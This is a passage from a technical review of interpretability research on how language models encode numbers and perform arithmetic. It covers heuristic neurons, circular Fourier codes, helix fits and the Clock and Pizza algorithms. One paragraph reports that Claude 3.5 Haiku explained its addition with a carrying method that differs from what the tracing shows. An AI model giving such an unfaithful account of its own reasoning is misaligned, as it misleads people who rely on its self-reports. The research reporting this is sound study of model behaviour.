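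The account explains mistakes less well. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, and those neurons promoted the correct answer only slightly less.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. The word "bag" implies that the rules are unordered and largely unrelated, which is harder to establish than the importance of the neurons. They chose the types by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories. Neurons that seem unrelated when examined one at a time could still be parts of an organised computation, and other researchers have since fitted periodic functions to the neurons of GPT-J and Llama. Nikankin and colleagues also note that models with single-digit tokens might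 work differently.

### The same neurons in words and code

If these neurons respond to numbers, and not just to the look of a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they should also matter when the same problem appears as a story or a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons separately for symbols, word problems and code. The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, the models retained most of their performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons.

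These models' accuracy depends heavily on how a problem is written. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the multiplication problems in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

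They infer that most failures come from the activations of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in more than one form of prompt, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the failures. In the successful run, these late neurons already carry information about the correct answer, so copying their activations into the failed run supplies that answer wherever the original error arose. The failed run might have gone wrong earlier, for example when attention brought the operands to the equals sign.

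The neurons' roles were also less stable than their importance. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B received exactly the same set of labels in all three forms, with a low of 20.1% in multiplication and a high of 53.9% in addition. Partial agreement was higher, since a neuron can have several labels. The overlap between the labels in any two forms averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical. A label taken from symbolic sums is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to a neuron's role in a word problem.

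### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a single sum through the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They analyzed features instead of neurons. To do this, they trained an approximate replacement for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they could then graph how features influence one another and the answer. They tested parts of these graphs by changing activations in the original model. To find out what an addition feature responds to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

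The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel pathways. One works with rough sizes: features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other works with last digits: a feature for numbers that end in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That second feature leads to one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and then to one for sums that end in 5.

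Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any rough estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to single out 95. The account needs no separate step for carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because a rough sum of the whole numbers already includes the carry.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup feature. It resembles one entry in a memorised addition table, which needs 55 entries to cover every pair of last digits if order does not matter. The feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements in which one measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

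Lindsey and colleagues tested this directly on the citation by replacing the lookup feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, with the new last digit matching that of 9 + 9 = 18. Only the last-digit account predicts in advance that the new year will end in 8, although a small shift in magnitude might also turn 1995 into 1998. Suppressing the lookup feature also changed the prediction, mainly through its effect on later features in the pathway.

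Lookup features can also serve as intermediate steps. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. Other features detect the multiplication that follows, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a different method: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same rough-size and last-digit features. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to calculate them through a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence about how it represents numbers.

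The replacement used in the trace does not reproduce the model perfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is also designed to describe activity with a small number of separate features, so it may return detectors even where the underlying representation is continuous. The same possibility arises with the model's features for counting characters in a line.

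### Neurons with a preferred number

A last-digit detector responds to many numbers of very different sizes, whereas each tuned neuron in the macaque recordings had a single preferred number. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons with a single preferred number in language models. Their August 2026 audit covered 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activity of its feed-forward neurons at the number.

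The first analysis ranked neurons by how strongly their activation correlated with the number n. The activation of all the top-ranked neurons rose or fell steadily with n, as the magnitude view would suggest. But this ranking almost guarantees that result, because a neuron whose activation peaks at 20 and weakens equally on both sides has a correlation with n close to zero and will never reach the top.

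Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can describe a steady change or a single peak, fits them. They classed a neuron as bell-shaped if it peaked inside the range and the quadratic fit much better than a straight line. Every model had hundreds or thousands of these neurons, but their share of the 30 best-tuned neurons varied widely between models. To check whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to the number or only to its written digits, they compared the neurons' activations for each number written as digits and as a word, such as "17" and "seventeen".

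| Model | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Correlation between digits and words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 14B | 27% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0.64 |

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the correlations were about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. This suggests that many neurons with bell-shaped response curves in these families respond partly to the number itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation was almost zero.

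The quadratic ranking can also misclassify neurons. A quadratic curve accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron that fires only for 17, so a strict one-number unit would fail the test. A neuron for numbers ending in 7 would also fail, because it would peak four times between 1 and 40. A neuron that followed a circle with a period of 50 or 100 could peak just once in this range and pass as bell-shaped. Recordings over a longer range would distinguish periodic neurons from bell-shaped ones. Wu and colleagues recorded the number neurons without altering them, so their audit does not show whether the models use these neurons in arithmetic.

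### What a detector reads

The evidence for units that detect properties of numbers is much better than the evidence for a separate unit for each number. Most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe respond to ranges, remainders or digit patterns, and the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku consist largely of features for approximate sizes and last digits. These units each represent a property, and the combination of properties identifies a particular number, such as 158.

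A neuron's response also doesn't show in what form the number reached it. Suppose the residual stream stores n on a circle with period 10, and a neuron's weights point towards the position of 8 on that circle:

w · x = cos(360° × (n − 8)/10)

With an offset b of −0.9, the neuron's input is 0.1 for numbers ending in 8, about −0.09 for numbers ending in 7 or 9, and lower for all others. If the function f turns negative inputs into zero, the neuron fires only for numbers ending in 8. In an analysis of single neurons it would look like a last-digit detector, even though the code in the residual stream is circular.

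A neuron could detect a range such as 150 to 180 in the same way from a larger circle or another curve. A single weighted sum could not do so from a straight magnitude direction, because it would only rise or only fall as the numbers grew. Neurons in Llama models multiply two sums, which makes them more flexible, but range detectors still fit more naturally with a curved input than with a straight one.

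Research on smaller networks also suggests that a network can store a number in a subspace, without a neuron for each value. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained recurrent networks and transformers on counting tasks. In the recurrent networks, they found number variables that behaved somewhat like variables in a computer program, but were graded rather than perfectly discrete. These variables were in subspaces, not in individual neurons. Recurrent networks carry a state from one step to the next, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how a transformer adds two numbers it has just read.

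### Whether neurons are the right units

A neuron that clearly detects a range of numbers during arithmetic might do something unrelated in other text, so many researchers have preferred learned features to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that preference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for a singular or plural verb, so a description in terms of neurons was about as compact as one in terms of learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the feed-forward layers' outputs, where each neuron's contribution is already mixed with the others.

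In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main job. Goodfire researchers then studied one newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that they could set the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they tested to zero with only a 2.9% rise in prediction error. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

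These figures are relevant to how far the bag of heuristics could extend, although they describe text in general and do not establish what any number neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons to account for one operation on short numbers in Llama 3 8B, and a similar account of a much larger model might need many more.

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time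 or less. A neuron that makes numbers ending in 5 more likely could similarly be active in sums, timetables and citations and still have a single role, much like the lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Models may also represent numbers differently in different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models pack extra features into nearly perpendicular directions of the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the feed-forward neurons, because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a model could have fairly distinct neurons for ranges and last digits while its residual stream represented the numbers themselves in another form.

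## The case for circular codes built on remainders

The residual stream could also hold numbers as angles on circles. In the strongest version of this view, small circles encode a number's exact remainders, and a larger circle or a straight direction encodes its rough size. This would explain how models can give exact answers when probes for magnitude recover only estimates. This code also suits addition, because adding two numbers adds their angles.

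### Looking for repeating patterns

Suppose you write out the embeddings of the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1, one below the other. Each column then shows how one entry of the vector changes from number to number. If an entry depended only on the last digit, its column would repeat every ten rows. If it followed the number's size, the column would drift slowly up or down. A Fourier transform breaks such columns into waves and measures the strength of each. For a wave with period T, it computes

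F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · e^(−2πi·n/T)

where e(n) is the embedding of n and the second factor is a point that travels once around a circle every T numbers. Patterns that repeat every T numbers build up in this sum, while others mostly cancel out. The squared length of F(T) is the power at that period, and researchers look for spikes in it.

A code with a separate unit for each number would spread its Fourier power evenly over all periods, and a magnitude code would put most of it at long periods. A pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Ten separate units, one for each last digit, would also produce spikes at those periods, so the spikes show that a code repeats but not that it is circular.

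*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers up to 520. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in transformers including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight models. The same spikes appeared in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word vectors. A spike does not guarantee that a model can use the remainder, but probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

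### Rough size and exact remainders

To find out what these waves do in a calculation, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.7% of the test problems. They then converted the output of each attention and feed-forward layer into scores for the possible answers. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others raised the scores of numbers at regular intervals. The feed-forward part of layer 33, for instance, raised the scores of even numbers. When the researchers kept only the five strongest waves in the final scores and added them up, the sum peaked at 108.

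The long waves are too flat to do this alone. Near the top of a wave with a period of 520, the values for 107 and 108 differ by less than 0.01% of the wave's height. On a wave with a period of 2, one of them is at the top and the other at the bottom.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the waves with periods above about 10 or those with periods below it, and measured the model's accuracy.

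| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched these roles. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers left answers off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but with the correct last digit. Removing the short waves from attention left answers off by less than 6. The answer's size came mainly from the feed-forward layers and its remainder mainly from attention, although the feed-forward layers contributed to both.

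This is good evidence that the model needs both kinds of information, but weaker evidence about how it stores a number, because the filter acts on the scores each layer gives to the answers. Separate detectors for even numbers, last digits and ranges could produce scores with the same waves.

Two models without this extra training, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar spikes when given four worked examples before each problem. Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to add from scratch, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings evidently contain something useful for exact addition, but because the researchers replaced them entirely, the result doesn't show whether the circles caused the improvement.

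### A circle for each decimal digit

A circle with period 10 gives only the last digit. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models have another circle for the tens digit, another for the hundreds digit, and so on. These digit circles differ from circles with longer periods. For example, 36 and 39 share a point on the tens-digit circle because both have 3 as their tens digit, but they are about 11° apart on a circle with period 100.

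Levy and Geva fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the whole numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit. Each probe takes two weighted sums of the model's vector for the number and is trained to give the digit's position on a circle. The circle's period is the number base, which is 10 for decimal digits. They used 1,800 numbers for training and the other 200 for testing, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right.

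| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 14 | 6% | 5% |

These are averages over all layers from the third onwards. In Mistral 7B's best layer, the base-10 probes were correct for every test number. The comparison is unfair to base 2, because a number like 1,500 has eleven binary digits and all of them have to be right. But base 14 needs only three digits, one fewer than base 10, and still did badly. A single circle for the whole value, with a period of 2,000 and neighbouring numbers only 0.18° apart, almost never gave the exact number.

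Levy and Geva also tested the probes, without further training, on numbers written as words. The probes identified "zero" to "fifty" from layer 14 of Llama 3 8B with 68.6% accuracy, so the circles do not merely reflect how the numerals look.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit of the first number to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit or subtracts 5 from it. If the model uses the circle for the tens digit, moving that digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. The answer was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. Shifting the vector along a magnitude direction instead produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

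Most attempts still missed the exact target, even though Levy and Geva multiplied the flipped part of the vector by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some of the information had already moved to later positions by layer 3, where they intervened.

### A helix for the numbers from 0 to 99

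The most detailed test of a circular code combines the circles with a magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, they found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction along which the vectors varied most was also close to a straight line in the number's value. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

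helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list in brackets has nine entries, one for magnitude and two for each circle. C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that turns each entry into a direction in the residual stream.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose T = 100 partly because of the spectrum and partly because they assumed that a model of decimal text would be biased towards multiples of ten. The spike at T = 2 was prominent when they analysed 360 consecutive numbers but disappeared when they added one more. They kept this period because it mattered in the causal tests and because later neurons respond to it.

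Those tests used activation patching with a synthetic vector. For example, when GPT-J is solving 58 + 21, the experimenters replace its vector for 58 with the one the helix formula gives for 36, and measure how much the model's raw score (logit) for 57, the answer to 36 + 21, goes up. For comparison, they separately patched in the model's actual vector for 36, the first nine principal components of that vector, the circles without the straight part, and a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The table gives the average gain at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

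| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

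For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real vector. The principal components are a demanding comparison because they come from the model's own vector for 36 and capture as much of the variation between numbers as nine directions can. The helix did better with a formula that has the same nine directions for every number, so it seems to capture the part of the vector that matters for addition, not just the part that varies most.

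A flexible formula might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls. They fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and tested it by patching on the other 20%, where it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer affected the answer. They also fitted a circle with T = 100 to all the numbers except those ending in 3. The omitted numbers fell roughly where the curve predicted, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's few directions from GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

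Adding the straight component raised the gain only from 6.83 to 7.21. But the circle with T = 100 already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, so a separate magnitude can add little over this range.

On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The difference was small on the last task, but the helix achieved only about two thirds of the effect of the real vector, even though the model just has to repeat a. GPT-J may copy a number by using information about the token itself that it doesn't need for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix is enough for addition but that number representations probably contain further structure.

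### The same circles in questions about months

A probe or a fitted curve can pick up patterns peculiar to the task used to find it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, guarded against this by finding circles in one task and testing them in others. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model arranges the twelve months in a circle at the position of the month's name. At the position where it combines the two inputs, however, it appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and to convert 14 to February only in later layers.

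Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these directions to change the sum inside questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", setting the sum to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally moved to the intended target in all three topics. This is better evidence than success on addition alone, because the probes were trained only on plain sums.

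Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the change for it to work, as Levy and Geva did in their experiment. They made each circle's radius ten times its normal size, and they acknowledge that these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

In another test, Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a question about months into a plain addition problem. The model often answered 14, as expected, but the probability of 114 also rose and sometimes exceeded that of 14. A code made of circles with periods up to 100 would produce this mistake, because 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. They suggest that counting months never requires the model to represent the hundreds.

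### Probes made of sine waves

If models store numbers as waves, a probe that assumes waves should recover more than one that assumes a straight line. This is hard to test with an ordinary classifier, because each model has only one embedding for a token such as 437, and the classifier cannot learn to recognise a token it has never seen in training.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, solved this by giving every number a fixed list of sine and cosine values, S(n). The probe learns two matrices, and scores each candidate n for an embedding x as

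score(n) = (W_out S(n)) · (W_in x)

The formula gives the list for 437, so the probe can identify 437 even if it wasn't trained on that number's embedding. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this on the numbers from 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They divided the numbers into twenty groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other nineteen.

For most models, the probe identified almost every unseen number exactly. It consistently beat probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic line or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order. The low precision of the magnitude probes described earlier therefore does not mean the models lack precise values.

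One experiment tied the pattern to the models' mistakes. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. After Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these numbers to fit the general pattern, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions involving them and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the experiment adjusted only four numbers.

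OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The probe did poorly and the embeddings had little visible regularity, yet the model got only 0.05% of its additions wrong. A model can evidently add short numbers accurately without clear waves in its embeddings. It may build circles after the embeddings, as GPT-J partly seems to. In GPT-J, the helix had a much stronger effect after the first layer than before it.

Different models seem to encode numbers in similar ways. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. For each pair of models, they checked whether numbers with similar embeddings in one also had similar embeddings in the other. The models agreed more closely on numbers than on a random sample of other tokens, although some Phi models matched the rest less well. The 63 strongest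 wave frequencies were also the same in all eight models. This is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest set on which all the models agreed. Still, other tokens did not show the same agreement.

They also tested the layers after the embedding, with numbers in passages about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. In most layers of six models, an improved probe identified the exact number more than 90% of the time. It did worst on the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others, which suggests that the code stays much the same as a number passes through the network. The training text mattered more than the layer. Probes trained on prose also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on bare sums did badly on ordinary prose.

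To test whether the wave pattern affects answers, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplication and division problems that a model had got wrong and pushed its activations towards the pattern for the correct result. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because they supplied the correct answer, the result shows that later layers can use a number in this form, but not that a poorly formed wave caused the original mistake.

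### Whether circles are the whole code

This account was familiar by October 2026, when *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors, summarised earlier work as showing that model families share sinusoidal representations of numbers. The clearest counterexample so far came the same month, from Gemma 4 12B, a newer model than most of those described above.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect on the answer rather than the shape. The researchers trained a procedure to find a small set of directions in which swapping the values from one problem into another also swaps the answers. They then checked how much those directions overlapped with the circles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions closest to the circles accounted for about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the closest 11 accounted for about 23% and the remaining 11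 for 7%, so most of the effect required both sets together.

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Llama set had 16 directions and the Gemma set had 22. But a more direct test led to the same conclusion. When Juan and colleagues changed only the positions on the circles, Llama's top answer became the intended number in 52% of cases, compared with about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

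Gemma has a visible circle for the last digit of the result, which appears at around layer 35 of 48, but the circle is not enough to control the answer. This may be because Gemma writes one digit at a time, so at this position it has to prepare the first digit while keeping the rest for later, whereas Llama writes a short answer as a single token. Nobody has tested this explanation. Juan and colleagues intervened on the result of a calculation, so their findings do not rule out that Gemma uses circles for the numbers in the question.

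Other codes may exist alongside circles, even in the models where circles work best. Levy and Geva say they have not shown that the digit circles are the only representation, and the exaggerated changes needed in Llama fit the idea that several copies of a number compete.

The evidence also covers a limited range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J's representations, so they kept to two-digit numbers. The sinusoidal probes cover the tokens from 0 to 999. Llama 3.2 1B splits longer numbers into several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover all of them from the vector at the last one. They recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable. The model could still use attention to fetch the earlier tokens from their own positions.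 Štefánik and colleagues tested only models with at most 30 billion parameters, all trained mainly on English text.

Fractions and negative numbers remain almost unexplored. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. A model may place the token 14 in 3.14 on the usual circles, but that would not show that the model represents it as fourteen hundredths, or that it represents 3.14 as less than 3.2. A model could represent −36 by keeping the angles for 36 and recording the sign in a separate direction, or by reversing the angles.

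## How addition is computed from circular codes

Researchers first worked out how a transformer adds angles in networks far smaller than any language model, each trained on a single task.

### Adding angles: the Clock

That task was modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the rest correctly. Each number was a separate token with no digits, so the model had to learn any order among the numbers from training.

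The trained network placed the numbers on circles. Its later layers used five of them, on which the number n sits at the angle 360° × kn/113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The periods, 113/k, run from about 2.2 to 8.1. To add two numbers, the network has to produce the point at the sum of their angles, and trigonometry gives its coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

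Here a and b are the two angles. The output weights then compare this point with the position of each candidate answer c. On one circle, c scores cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The total score is the sum over all five circles, because on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but on the circle with k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990. Later papers call this method the Clock.

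The formulas multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, but transformers have few ways to multiply activations. Attention adds the two vectors it brings to the equals sign, and each neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. In a weighted sum, changing a has the same effect whatever b is. But turning a from 0° to 90° lowers cos(a + b) from 1 to 0 when b is 0° and raises it from 0 to 1 when b is 270°, so no weighted sum of the coordinates can compute it. A magnitude code would avoid the problem, since vectors that extend 36 and 59 units along the same direction add up to one that extends 95 units.

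Attention is one way to multiply, because a head scales the information it carries by an attention weight that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, the weight and the information followed the same circle, so the output contained the products that the formulas need. The other two heads mainly made the circles larger. Attention therefore supplies the products for two of the five circles, and the feed-forward layer must supply them for the other three.

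The neurons fit this description. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from the sines and cosines of one circle, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Removing the waves of any one of the five circles from the network's scores increased its loss, the measure of error used in training. Keeping only the five circles' waves reduced the loss by 70%. Four more networks, which started from different random weights, used the same method with three or four circles.

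### 36 + 59 by angles

With periods that suit decimal numbers, the Clock solves an ordinary sum. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The formulas give the same result. Since cos 216° ≈ −0.81, sin 216° ≈ −0.59, cos 324° ≈ 0.81 and sin 324° ≈ −0.59,

cos(a + b) ≈ (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1

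sin(a + b) ≈ (−0.59 × 0.81) + (−0.81 × −0.59) = 0

and the point (−1, 0) lies at 180°. On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6°, and 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

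As in Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum, carrying needs no separate step. The 10 in 6 + 9 = 15 is a full turn on the small circle, so it leaves the position there unchanged. But sums of 100 or more wrap around the circle with T = 100. For 58 + 67, that circle gives 208.8° + 241.2° = 450°, or 90°, which is the position of both 25 and 125.

### Averaging instead of multiplying: the Pizza

A network can also add using circular codes without multiplying the two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads always gave both numbers equal weight and could not multiply them. These networks still reached perfect accuracy and also arranged the numbers on circles.

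They worked with the average of the two vectors. In 36 + 59, the points on the circle with T = 10 are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59), and their average is (0, −0.59). This point lies inside the circle at 270°, halfway between 216° and 324°. Doubling 270° gives 540°, or 180°, and the last digit is again 5. In general,

average = cos((a − b)/2) × (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum on the circle have their averages on one line through the centre. The network has to find out which line is nearest, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza, hence the name.

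Doubling the angle takes only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that turn negative inputs into zero can produce absolute values easily, with one neuron handling positive inputs and another negative ones. In place of the Clock's score, the Pizza gives each candidate approximately

score(c) = |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The method's weakness comes from the first factor. If the two numbers lie opposite each other, their average is at the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. On the circle with T = 10, this happens whenever the last digits are five apart. For example, 1 + 6 and 2 + 7 both have their average at the centre, although the sums are 7 and 9. The network needs other circles to add such pairs.

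Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of a network's circles. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock and reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

Between these extremes, stronger attention favoured the Clock and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Some networks probably used one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Many networks used neither method, even with perfect accuracy. By the study's strict standard, only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues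 did not analyse in detail.

### The circuit in GPT-J

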